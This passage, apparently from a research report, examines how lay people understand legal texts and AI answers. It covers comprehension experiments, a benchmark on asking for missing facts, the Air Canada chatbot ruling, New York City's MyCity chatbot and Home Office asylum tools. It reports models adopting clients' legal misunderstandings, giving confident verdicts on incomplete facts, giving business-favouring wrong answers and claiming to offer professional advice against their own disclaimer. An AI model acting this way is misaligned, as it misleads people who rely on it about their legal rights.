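Plain-language notes beside the important terms didn't help on the first attempt, as the two groups that saw them averaged 54% and 52%. Some parents who scored too low learned which questions they had got wrong, reviewed the material and retook the quiz, and 66% of them improved. Some of that gain is due to repetition or luck, but having a specific question in mind may help a reader more than clearer wording. If so, assistants that answer questions could be useful, although this study didn't test one.

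Lay people also know less than lawyers about how legal texts usually work. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) hid a term in each of several contracts and had lay people, lawyers and models predict it from the surrounding text. Lawyers predicted nearly 60% of the hidden terms correctly. Lay people did better than chance overall, but on the contract they found hardest they were right only 32% of the time, seven percentage points above chance. The leading models were right more than 90% of the time on that contract.

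Models are very familiar with typical contracts, which helps them on this task. But a tenant with an unusual lease needs to know its actual terms, and a model that is very good at predicting usual terms could still get the unusual ones wrong.

### What an AI explanation adds

The largest experiment on comprehension comes from Google. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) simplified 31 short texts using Gemini 1.5 Flash, which has since been replaced. They randomly assigned 4,563 people to read the original, the simplified version or both. Each text came with two five-option multiple-choice questions.

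People answered 44.3% of the questions correctly with the original text in front of them and 48.2% with the simplified version. Guessing would give 20%. The participants were paid for taking a survey and may have hurried, which would lower both scores.

The gain was 3.5 percentage points for legal texts, such as housing documents and contracts, compared with 14.6 points for medical research. A likely reason is that medical articles are hard mainly because of their vocabulary, which a model can replace, while a legal rule written in ordinary words can still be hard to follow because of how its conditions combine. The legal result is based on only five texts and ten questions.

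Simplification also raised people's confidence, including on legal texts. In biology and literature, confidence rose although the study reports no clear gain in accuracy. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor measure of comprehension.

Were the simplified texts accurate? The question writers worked from the originals without seeing the simplified versions, so a version that lost the relevant point would have cost its readers marks. But the ten legal questions could cover only part of the content. During development, the researchers relied on other Gemini models to judge each version, using this score:

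score = readability − (sum of error weights) / 10

Readability ran from 1 to 10. A missing claim had a weight of 2 and a false addition a weight of 4. Each missing claim lowered the score by only 0.2, so a one-point gain in readability could make up for five missing claims, which in a lease might include an exception that the tenant needs.

The researchers also chose short texts because, in a pilot, longer ones had turned the exercise from understanding a text into searching it. Searching is a large part of the difficulty of reading a statute, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether an assistant would help when a definition or exception is several pages away.

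Being able to ask follow-up questions might help readers more than a fixed rewrite. *ReLay* (2026) compared interactive AI summaries with fixed, human-written ones in a study of 50 people. Participants who sent more messages did not gain significantly more in comprehension, and neither education nor health literacy predicted who benefited. With so few participants, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The AI summaries were also shorter (an average of 285 words, compared with 398), so any advantage may be partly due to length.

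Some experiments test understanding with questions that are too easy. *Translating Legalese* (2023) compared AI summaries with expert ones by having 120 people read passages about US Supreme Court decisions in July 2023. The two factual questions were which area of law a case concerned and which way the court had decided. A reader could answer both correctly without knowing whether the decision applied to their own situation.

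Results for privacy policies are more favourable to AI help. *Smart Privacy Policy Assistant* (2026) reports that people who used its assistant understood data collection and sharing significantly better than people who read the same policies without it, and took about as long. Freiberger, Fleig and Buchmann (2025), in *You don't need a university degree to comprehend data protection this way*, tested a browser extension with 22 users. The extension made them more aware of privacy issues, but they had trouble deciding how far to trust it. The example of the parents who felt well informed after ten seconds suggests that users' own reports are not enough to measure understanding. *Helping Johnny Make Sense of Privacy Policies with LLMs* (2025), which covers another such tool, calls for objective comprehension tests as well.

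### Legal advice from a model and from lawyers

Trusting an answer is different from understanding it. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024), presented at the CHI conference in 2025, reports three experiments with 288 people in the UK. The experiments used 18 situations in traffic, planning and property law, inspired by real questions on an online forum. GPT-4o and three lawyers each wrote short advice for every situation.

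In two of the experiments, each participant read nine pieces of advice from the model and nine from lawyers. For each piece, they rated how strongly they agreed, on a scale from 1 to 9, that they would feel confident acting on it. The table shows the average ratings.

| Experiment | Participants | Model's advice | Lawyers' advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| First, source named | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
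| Repeat, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

When the source was hidden, people were slightly more willing to act on the model's advice than on the lawyers'. A repeat of the experiment found the same preference, but about half as large. When the researchers named the source, the difference was no longer significant, mainly because the lawyers' ratings rose. The evidence that naming the source matters is weak, since the researchers calculated that the data favour such an effect over no effect by only about 1.6 to 1.

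Labelling the model's advice "written by an LLM" did not make people wary of it, which matters for readers' safety. Those who saw the label rated the advice at least as highly as those who didn't.

In the remaining experiment, 110 people judged whether a lawyer or a model had written each text. Given one text of each kind, a typical participant would have a 59% chance of rating the lawyer's text as more likely to be written by a lawyer, compared with 50% by guessing. People could therefore sometimes recognise the model's style, but this does not help them spot mistakes.

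Schneiders and colleagues did not check whether the advice was correct. One of their printed examples suggests why this matters. A man had built a metal fence and believed that he needed planning permission, which the council had refused. GPT-4o's answer did not correct this belief and advised him to "comply with the council's directives". The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits needs no permission, whatever its material or colour, unless the property is listed or in a protected area. If the lawyer is right, someone who followed the model's advice might take down a lawful fence.

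In the other example, the user named a "Road Traffic Offenses law". GPT-4o treated this as a real statute and described an offence of obstructing the road. The lawyer inferred that the user meant section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which covers something else. A lay reader would have no way to choose between the two answers, and GPT-4o's answer fits the question better.

It is unclear why people preferred the model's advice. It averaged 124 words, against 170 for the lawyers' advice, but scored as harder to read. Participants may have mistaken complicated language for quality, or the lawyers' hedging may have put them off. Participants did not have to act on the advice, so their ratings may also overstate how readily they would follow it in their own case, such as one about a fence or a driving licence.

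### Whether readers check the source

Readers who can't judge an answer can still look up the passage it cites, but few do. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, invited 303 people in March 2024 to ask GPT-4 ten questions of their own. Each answer had zero, one or five citations, shown as numbers that revealed a web address when the reader hovered over them. Participants hovered over citations in 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, just under 10%. This figure overstates how often they checked the cited passage, because they could see the address without opening the page.

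The citations still raised trust, and one raised it as much as five. Even random citations, taken from other people's questions, made answers seem more trustworthy than no citations, though less so than relevant ones. Readers could spot a random citation only by checking it, so this difference presumably comes from the minority who checked. People who checked gave lower ratings, either because they were already suspicious or because of what they found.

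In a larger experiment, Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed 4,927 American adults answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine set questions on subjects such as vaccines and gun control. References increased trust by the same amount whether the links were valid, broken or invented. This increase was larger among people with less education. Participants rated the answers' credibility, but the study didn't measure whether anyone relied on a false answer.

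Li and Aral also tested a kind of warning that coloured parts of an answer to show where the model was more or less certain. The colouring reduced trust whether it marked high or low confidence. Readers seem to have taken any colouring as a reason to doubt the whole answer. That may make them more careful, but it doesn't help them find which sentences are unreliable.

Browsing records suggest that people check AI answers even less in ordinary life. Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* uses browsing records from 900 American adults in March 2025. According to PPC Land's *AI search summaries reduce link clicks for Google users*, people clicked a link inside the AI summary in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. Many of those searches were probably too trivial to check.

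In Pew's better-known comparison, people clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits with an AI summary and 15% of visits without one. Part of this difference is due to the kind of search. Li and Aral found that Google showed AI results for 49% of searches phrased as questions but only 4% of searches for a particular website, and someone looking for a particular website will naturally click on it.

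All these studies tested links. A quotation beside each claim might work better because readers wouldn't have to click, particularly if it included the whole subsection. It still would not show an exception in a schedule.

Stanford Law School's published criteria for judging AI answers to legal questions include a warning of possible mistakes and a recommendation to consult a lawyer. Lawyers and regulators often treat both as essential. The experiments give little reason to expect a general warning to help much. Another criterion, that the answer should ask the user for missing information, addresses a cause of wrong answers.

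### How lay questions differ from test questions

Most legal tests for AI use questions that someone with legal training has already prepared. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* argues that this preparation, picking the relevant facts out of a long story and putting them in order, is a large part of a lawyer's job. Test scores are therefore an upper limit on how well a model would serve someone without a lawyer. In a 2022 experiment that the paper cites, lay people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts, and retired judges who didn't know who had written each claim rated the lay drafts lower.

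The paper's own test covers much less. It added typing errors or descriptions of beautiful scenery to 100 multiple-choice law exam questions and gave them to three small OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4o mini. Accuracy generally fell, but up to half the words had typing errors, people rarely describe scenery when they ask a legal question, and stronger models would probably lose less accuracy. The test also didn't include questions with missing facts or mistaken assumptions, which are more likely to change the answer.

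Another problem is that readers' everyday words may not match the terms used in the law. For *Experimenting with Legal AI Solutions*, Li, Bhambhoria and colleagues (2024) collected 323 real questions from a legal advice forum. In one, a father has taken the family dog during a divorce, and the writer fears that he will give it away. The family is concerned with who will look after the dog, but Ontario law treats a dog as personal property, so the ownership papers and who paid for it also matter. Someone who searched a statute for "custody" might find only rules about children. Tax law can surprise people in the same way, as with the house given to a sister.

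On these questions, GPT-4 Turbo contradicted the expert's answer 4.4% of the time, and GPT-3.5 did so 11.8% of the time. These are good results for models that are now old. But another version of GPT-4 graded the answers and checked only for contradictions, not omissions.

Many people want an explanation of the law rather than a judgment on their case. *LLMs & Legal Aid* (2025) analysed real queries to a tool from the non-profit organisation Frank Bold and found that nearly 65% were requests for information about the law. An assistant needs fewer personal details to answer these, but the details become important once readers apply the explanation to their own situation, which they may never describe to the assistant.

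Mistaken assumptions are harder to handle in a conversation than in a single question. *DLawBench* (2026), which tests models in simulated legal consultations, found that the models may adopt a client's misunderstanding of the law and present it as a professional conclusion. The models also did worse with the clients who most needed guidance. In the GDPR tests, by contrast, the tidily worded "citizen" questions were often the easiest.

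### Asking for the missing facts

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often people leave out decisive facts when they describe a case to a legal assistant (*LexPilot*). They gave 16 students the facts of real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each, then had them write to the assistant from memory. Each case had two decisive facts. Law students included 86.6% of these facts and the other students 68.1%, in messages of similar length. Of the 400 messages from students without legal training, 176 lacked at least one decisive fact, compared with 83 of the 400 from law students. People would remember their own dispute better than a stranger's, but they still might not know which parts of it matter.

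The researchers then gave the incomplete messages to GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5. The models explicitly pointed out the missing information in only 4% to 7% of their replies, and predicted the verdict anyway in 34% to 41%. In one case, a farmer wanted compensation for cornstalks that a neighbour had taken after the two had signed a settlement. The farmer didn't mention whether the settlement gave the neighbour the cornstalks, but Kimi K2.5 replied, "Yes, you can absolutely sue her."

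The lowest figure somewhat understates how well the models did, because in another 27% to 35% of replies they explained how the outcome would depend on the missing facts.

For the main benchmark, Zhang and colleagues built a complete and an incomplete consultation from each of 432 court judgments. They tested ten models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which now have successors. The prompt told each model to ask for any missing essential facts, and another model played the client. The tested model then predicted whether the court had supported, partly supported or dismissed each claim.

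The score, *quadratic weighted kappa*, compares the errors with those expected by chance:

κ = 1 − (weighted errors observed) / (weighted errors expected by chance)

Perfect predictions score 1, and predictions no better than chance score 0. Confusing "supported" with "dismissed" counts four times as much as confusing either with "partly supported". The table gives the scores for three models.

| Model | No questions | Model's own questions | Questions that recover the facts | Questions that miss them | Complete facts from the start |
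|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.431 | 0.518 | 0.557 | 0.386 | 0.646 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.428 | 0.479 | 0.532 | 0.373 | 0.623 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.357 | 0.428 | 0.488 | 0.303 | 0.592 |

Asking questions helped all three models, but it closed only 26% to 40% of the gap between their performance with incomplete facts and with complete facts. When their questions missed the decisive facts, the models did worse than when they asked none. Irrelevant details may have distracted them, or the exchange may have made the case look complete. Such an exchange could give a client the same false impression.

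Even strong models have difficulty choosing the right question. When the researchers required Claude Opus 5 to ask a question, it failed to ask a useful one within two attempts in 26% of cases.

Real conversations would probably go less well, because the simulated client was cooperative and had the relevant facts. But predicting a court's verdict is much harder than explaining a passage. An assistant that has the law in its context could take the conditions from the text and ask about each one, whereas the models in this test had to work out which facts were in dispute.

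People seem to like assistants that ask clarifying questions. In *Intelligent Legal Assistant* (2025), 90% of evaluators preferred such a system, and they rated its accuracy at 4.8, compared with 3.2 for GPT-4o. But, as with GOV.UK Chat, users' satisfaction is weak evidence that the answers are accurate.

### When a quick answer is better than no reading

Without an assistant, a parent who spends ten seconds on a privacy policy will probably agree to it without knowing the terms. Even an imperfect explanation could alert that parent that a child's data will be shared. If the explanation contains a mistake, the parent may be no worse off than before, since nearly everyone in the experiment consented anyway.

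The balance of benefit and harm is different when an answer leads someone to do something they would otherwise have put off or asked about. A homeowner who is told by a chatbot that giving away a house is tax-free might otherwise have called an adviser first. If an assistant is right nine times out of ten, its users gain on average only when a wrong answer does less than nine times as much harm as a right answer does good. That may well be true of a question about which form to use, but it probably isn't true of one about an appeal deadline.

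People without legal training or much education may gain the most from a plain answer, because the original text is hardest for them. They are also more likely to leave out a fact that would change the answer, and to be reassured by references, even invalid ones. When a decision is hard to reverse, they would do better to use the assistant to find the right passage and prepare questions for an adviser than to act on its conclusion.

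## Disputes over wrong answers: Air Canada, New York City and the Home Office

Outside experiments, a wrong answer can cost the reader money. Jake Moffatt, an Air Canada customer, paid several hundred dollars too much after acting on a chatbot's answer, and took the airline to a tribunal. The ruling is probably the best known on whether an organisation is responsible for what its chatbot tells people. Soon afterwards, journalists found that New York City's chatbot was telling business owners they could do things that the law forbids. In Britain, campaigners want the Home Office, the interior ministry, to stop using two tools in asylum cases. Wrong answers from these tools harm asylum seekers, although civil servants are the ones who read them.

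### A bereavement fare

Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares, the reduced fares the airline offers after a death in the immediate family. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), a decision of a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, quotes the chatbot's answer from Moffatt's screenshot. According to that answer, customers who needed to travel immediately or had "already travelled" could get the reduced rate by submitting a refund form within 90 days of the ticket's date of issue.

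The words "bereavement fares" in the answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel. The policy on that page contradicted the answer, because it did not allow customers to claim the reduced fare after they had completed their travel.

Moffatt booked a flight from Vancouver to Toronto for 794.98 Canadian dollars and, five days later, a flight back for $845.38. An employee had said by phone that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there is no evidence that the employee mentioned when to apply. Moffatt applied on 17 November, a day before the return flight. Rivers does not discuss whether the policy might have covered the return ticket anyway. In February 2023, after months of emails, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot, but Moffatt still got no refund.

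### Why the airline had to pay

Rivers treated the claim as *negligent misrepresentation*. Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed him a duty of care, that its statement was untrue or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that he reasonably relied on it, and that this caused a loss. Air Canada owed the duty because Moffatt was its customer. The harder questions were who was responsible for the chatbot and whether Moffatt should have checked its answer.

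Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers interpreted this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, though the airline had not put it that way, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for all the information there, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot.

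The airline's better argument was that the linked page gave the correct rule. Rivers answered that Air Canada had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no reason to know which part was accurate.

This reasoning fits how people behave. Readers in the experiment by Ding and colleagues rarely looked at citations, so a law that protected only customers who opened every link would protect very few people. However, under this reasoning a company gets no credit for linking to the rule, although a link is the main way an assistant lets readers check an answer. The reasoning is most convincing when the answer is as definite as this one, with a deadline and a form to fill in, because nothing in it suggests a need to look further.

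Air Canada also relied on its tariff, the document that sets out its terms, but did not give the tribunal the relevant part. So Rivers did not have to decide whether a company's terms could override its chatbot's answer.

The two flights would have cost $979.48 at the reduced fare, including taxes and charges. Rivers subtracted this from a total price of $1,630.36 and awarded the $650.88 difference, plus $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02. But the two ticket prices in the decision add up to $1,640.36, so the award appears to be $10 too low.

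### How far the ruling reaches

Business Law Today points out that the ruling in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* is not a court decision, and courts in British Columbia and elsewhere are free to decide differently. In an email to other legal scholars titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, Hedley (2024) called it a "low-level decision" that analysed the problem rather superficially, but expected many similar cases to follow.

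The facts were also unusually favourable to the customer. Moffatt had a screenshot, an employee had admitted the mistake, and the airline didn't produce its terms or give a reason for its main argument. Rivers doesn't mention any warning beside the chatbot. With a clear warning, Air Canada could have argued that it wasn't reasonable to rely on the answer. A British taxpayer who relies on GOV.UK Chat faces this difficulty and must also meet a stricter test.

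The ruling is also unclear about how careful a company has to be. Negligence normally depends on whether someone took reasonable care, not just on whether they made a mistake. Rivers found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care, but did not discuss what testing or supervision would have been enough. The omission hardly mattered if the chatbot returned text staff had written in advance, because someone could have checked that text against the policy. It probably did, since the conversation took place before OpenAI released ChatGPT, but Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked.

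Nobody can read all of a language model's answers in advance. Suppose a company tests its assistant thoroughly, finds that 98% of the answers are correct and fixes the errors it finds. A customer who later receives a wrong answer could rely on Rivers's statement that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and the company could reply that it took reasonable care. *Moffatt* doesn't settle which argument should succeed. I think the customer has the better case when the answer concerns the company's own prices or refunds, because the company chose to use the assistant and can spread the cost of its mistakes over all its customers.

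### New York City's chatbot for businesses

In October 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to answer business owners' questions about city rules. It was part of the MyCity project and ran on Microsoft's AI service. According to THE CITY (2024), a local news organisation that reported the story with The Markup, which investigates technology, the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages for businesses.

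The Markup published its tests of the chatbot on 29 March 2024. When its journalists asked whether a business could refuse cash, the chatbot said yes. A city law from 2020 requires shops and restaurants to accept cash, with a few exceptions such as online orders. A café owner who relied on the chatbot's answer could face a penalty for refusing cash, and customers without a bank card would have to go elsewhere.

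The chatbot also replied that employers could take a share of their workers' tips. Section 196-d of New York's Labor Law forbids employers to demand, accept or keep any part of those tips. If an employer followed this answer, the workers would lose money first, and the employer might have to repay it later. Another reply was that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers, which is illegal except in rare circumstances. Allen reported for Reuters that the chatbot had also answered that no rule required employers to give notice of schedule changes. The city has such a rule for fast-food and retail workers.

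All four wrong answers favoured the business. Four examples are too few to establish a pattern, and the journalists chose the topics. Still, an owner who hopes to save on card fees or wages has little reason to doubt an answer that allows it.

The answers also varied. When a tenants' lawyer asked whether New Yorkers could withhold rent if the landlord didn't make repairs, the chatbot answered "no". The journalists then asked the same question twice in the same words and got two very different answers. Someone who asks again to be sure may get a different answer without learning which one is right, and an official who tries to reproduce a reported error may not see it.

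The Markup and THE CITY did not grade a representative sample, so their tests don't show how often the chatbot was wrong. Their reports also don't describe anyone who broke the law because of an answer. But they asked questions that were ordinary for a business owner, about rules that were not obscure.

### The city's reply and the end of the chatbot

Mayor Eric Adams conceded that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but kept it online, the Associated Press reported (Offenhartz, 2024, *New York City's AI chatbot*). He promised to fix the problems and have "the best chatbot system on the globe". An adviser compared the chatbot to the online map service MapQuest, which also made mistakes in its early days and then improved.

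The comparison is fair about the technology, since newer models do much better when given the right text. But a business owner may not discover a legal mistake until an inspector visits or someone sues, whereas a driver usually notices bad directions on the way.

The city also changed the warning on the chatbot's page. Before the investigation, it warned that the chatbot might occasionally produce incorrect, harmful or biased content. Afterwards, it called the chatbot a "beta product" and told users to double-check its answers and not to use them "as legal or professional advice". But the city had built the chatbot to answer legal questions, such as whether a shop may refuse cash, so users who followed the warning could hardly use it for its main purpose.

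The chatbot also contradicted the warning. When The Markup asked about using it for professional business advice, it answered, "Yes, you can use this bot for professional business advice." The warning on the web page apparently either was not in the model's context or did not affect its answer.

A month before, the Air Canada ruling had come up at a panel where city officials praised the chatbot. Kevin Kim, the commissioner for small businesses, said, "That can't happen to government." Kim meant that a government had to avoid losing people's trust in that way. The remark may also be true legally, because Rivers based the airline's duty on a commercial relationship, which a city doesn't have with the people who ask about its rules. American courts also rarely stop a government from enforcing a law because an official misstated it. A café owner who was fined for refusing cash on the chatbot's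 advice would probably have had to pay.

According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), the city later improved some answers and seems to have limited the questions that the chatbot would answer. Users also had to accept its limitations before they could start. In January 2026, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and announced that the city would close it to save money. He put the cost at around half a million dollars. Building its foundations had reportedly cost nearly $600,000, and its running cost is unclear. By 4 February, almost two years after the wrong answers became public, the city had taken the chatbot down and posted a notice that the "beta test has ended".

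### Two tools for asylum caseworkers

Home Office caseworkers decide whether people can stay in Britain as refugees. For each claim, they interview the person and compare the account with what is known about the person's country. The department has one AI tool for the interviews and another for the country information. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes how the tools work.

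The Home Office's Asylum Policy Search tool lets caseworkers type a question into a chat window. It then finds and summarises the relevant parts of the department's Country Policy and Information Notes and its replies to earlier requests for country information. The tool is similar to GOV.UK Chat, but its users are officials. The Home Office designed it so that caseworkers also have to open the full document before they rely on the summary.

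The Asylum Case Summarisation tool turns the transcript of an interview, which can exceed 50 pages, into a short summary that helps the caseworker recall the case. It does not answer questions, and its source text is the claimant's own account.

An omission by either tool could change the outcome. Suppose a country note states that the police generally protect women from violent relatives, but not when the relative has influence with the police. If the policy search leaves out the exception, the caseworker may conclude that a woman would be safe in her home country. The same could happen if the policy search includes the exception but the interview summary omits that her husband's brother is a police officer.

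Open Rights Group, a British digital rights campaign group, says both tools use OpenAI's GPT-4o, a model released in 2024. No published government document names the model. Every caseworker deciding asylum claims has had the search tool since July 2025 and the summary tool since April 2026.

### What the pilots measured

The Home Office tested the tools separately between May and December 2024. It compared caseworkers who had a tool with others who did not.

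| | Policy search | Interview summary |
|---|---|---|
| Cases logged with the tool | 270 | 334 |
| Cases logged without it | 214 | 95 |
| Average time saved per case | 37 minutes | 23 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 39 | 26 |
| Users not confident in accuracy | 5% | 23% "not fully confident" |

Users of the search tool reported that 82% of their queries produced sufficient information and references. Of the 39 survey respondents, about 31 (79%) were confident that the answers matched the country notes. This measures trust rather than accuracy. The department published no comparison of the tool's answers with the notes, which would reveal any unsupported claims or omissions.

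Specialists read every summary the summary tool produced before a caseworker could use it, and removed 9% because of inaccuracies or missing information. The pilot's results on time savings and decision quality therefore apply only to summaries that had already passed this check.

The Home Office concluded that neither tool appeared to make decisions better or worse, because a similar share of decisions passed its quality review with and without the tools. It did not say how many decisions it reviewed. The standard of comparison was also low. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026), the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, calculated that only 54% of decisions in the 12 months to October 2025 reached the two best quality grades, against a target of 75%. The department's own figure was 62%. Tuckett attributed the problem to factors such as rushed recruitment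 and a focus on productivity, not to AI. But when so many decisions have other faults, a small review could easily miss a few extra faults caused by a tool.

The department acknowledged that the pilots were small and relied on what staff reported, and it recommended a full evaluation after the rollout. Even so, *Asylum* (Norris, 2026), a minister's written answer to Parliament, repeated the pilot's time savings in March 2026, when every caseworker already had the search tool. *Secretary of State for the Home Department (Home Office)* (ICO, 2026), a decision by the freedom of information regulator, allowed the department to withhold further information about the pilots' evaluation.

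### The Open Rights Group's findings

Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published on 12 October 2026, draws on parliamentary questions, ministers' letters and freedom of information requests. The organisation wants a ban on AI in immigration decisions, but most of the report's evidence comes from the government's replies.

It found that nobody checks the quality of the search tool's text. According to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, the minister Anna Turley confirmed in August that testing of that tool had stopped. The tool therefore has no public error rate, although it has been in use longer and its answers are easier to check, because the source texts are the department's own documents.

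Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from the summary tool between April and July 2026. Of these, 139 passed, 45 (22%) failed and 19 did neither. A second review covered 56 of the doubtful summaries and failed 30. If the second review is more reliable, about 15% of the sample was unfit for use. Open Rights Group gives both figures and concludes that the error rate is higher than the 9% in the pilot.

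That may be true, but the two checks used different criteria. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) quotes the department's definition of a failure, under which a summary fails if specialists judge it "not useful as a case-orientation aid" or score it 2 or below for consistency. They also score relevance, which includes whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score alone can't make it fail. The pilot removed summaries with missing information. The new rate could therefore exclude some omissions that the pilot counted, and include summaries that were accurate but unhelpful.

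Open Rights Group also objects that specialists checked only 0.3% of the summaries. This figure is unreliable because the department hasn't disclosed how many summaries the tool produced. The estimate of 70,000 summaries comes from multiplying an average monthly caseload by four, which may count the same case more than once. Tuckett reported that only about 58,500 cases were awaiting a first decision in October 2025.

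If the 203 summaries were a random sample, the true rate of first-stage failures would probably be between 16% and 28%, whether the tool had written 20,000 summaries or 70,000. That estimate is accurate enough to show that the tool needs improvement. In the pilot, a specialist caught a bad summary before anyone used it. Checking only a sample leaves nearly all the bad summaries in the case files, which is a more serious problem than the size of the sample.

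EIN also reports that the average number of first decisions per month since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. The minutes saved in the pilot have therefore not produced a visible gain across the system, but these figures don't show that the tools slowed anyone down, because staffing and the mix of cases also changed.

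### The Home Office's defence

The department mainly answers that people make the decisions. In Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a spokesperson says that the tools only help caseworkers to navigate interview records and policy information, and "cannot be used in isolation". The spokesperson added that the department monitors the tools regularly and has committed to publishing updated evaluations. According to Illingworth, ministers have ruled out an independent audit for now because the tools are still at an early stage. The Home Office has already given both tools to every caseworker, which weakens that reason.

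Illingworth sees a contradiction in the claim that caseworkers read every document and also save 23 minutes per transcript. That saving was 32% of the reading time, so the average fell from about 72 minutes to 49. Illingworth concludes that the summary saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read it instead of the record. Another explanation is that people read faster when they already know the outline of a story. The pilot's results don't show which explanation is right. The difference matters because only a caseworker who reads the whole transcript can catch an omission in the summary.

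Caseworkers are also less expert than the defence implies. Tuckett found that they typically left the job after about 11 months, and 44% of those who answered a survey had received no mentoring. About 84% believed senior managers put quantity before quality. The Home Office expected the search tool to be especially useful to new staff, who are the least likely to notice that an answer has left something out. The summary tool made checking harder still in the pilot, because its designers had kept it simple by omitting references to where in the transcript each statement came from.

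The borders inspectorate may look into the tools next. Bot Mutiny reports that the inspectorate has asked Open Rights Group for more information while it plans its inspections, but would not confirm that it was considering the subject.

### Who could notice, correct and pay

| Tool | Who could notice an error | Who could correct it | Who bears the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada's chatbot | a customer who opened the link | the airline | the customer, until the tribunal's ruling |
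| MyCity | an owner who checked the law | the city | the owner, and workers, tenants or customers |
| Policy search | a caseworker who opened the country note, or the claimant's lawyer | the caseworker, or a judge on appeal | the claimant |
| Interview summary | a caseworker who read the whole transcript | the caseworker | the claimant |

Moffatt had the strongest position of all these people, because the same person read the answer, acted on it, lost money and kept the evidence. Even so, recovering $812.02 took 15 months. Most customers would presumably give up sooner, so a lack of complaints doesn't show that a company's chatbot is accurate. The Home Office likewise can't infer accuracy from its inbox for bad summaries, which received seven reports in four months while specialists found 45 failures in a sample of 203.

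Some of the people MyCity put at risk never saw the chatbot. A waiter whose employer kept part of the tips would not have known that the idea came from the city's website. The waiter could still look up the law or complain, because he or she could see that the employer was taking tips.

An asylum seeker has less basis for disputing an error. Turley wrote that claimants "are not specifically told AI has been used in the consideration of their claim". *Moffatt* would do little to help them, because negligent misrepresentation requires the injured person to have relied on the statement, and here the caseworker relied on it. A claimant would have to appeal, challenge the process in court or use data protection law. A legal opinion that Open Rights Group commissioned in March 2026 found that the Home Office may be breaching data protection law if it denies claimants the chance to correct inaccurate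 summaries.

An error in a country document may at least come to light, because the refusal letter may cite the document and the notes are public. The Law Platform describes the case of a Moroccan woman who said she had fled a forced marriage and years of abuse. The Home Office refused her claim in a letter that she and the judge could read. The letter cited a country note of July 2021 as saying that Morocco offered women in her situation sufficient protection. The judge found that no such note existed and asked whether the department had used AI. It is not known whether it had, or whether the search tool was involved.

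An interview summary never reaches anyone outside the department. The claimant knows best which facts are missing from it and can already correct the interview record, but may not see the summary that the caseworker reads. Sending the claimant both documents would take time and often require a translator, but it would let someone with a strong reason to read the summary closely check it for errors.
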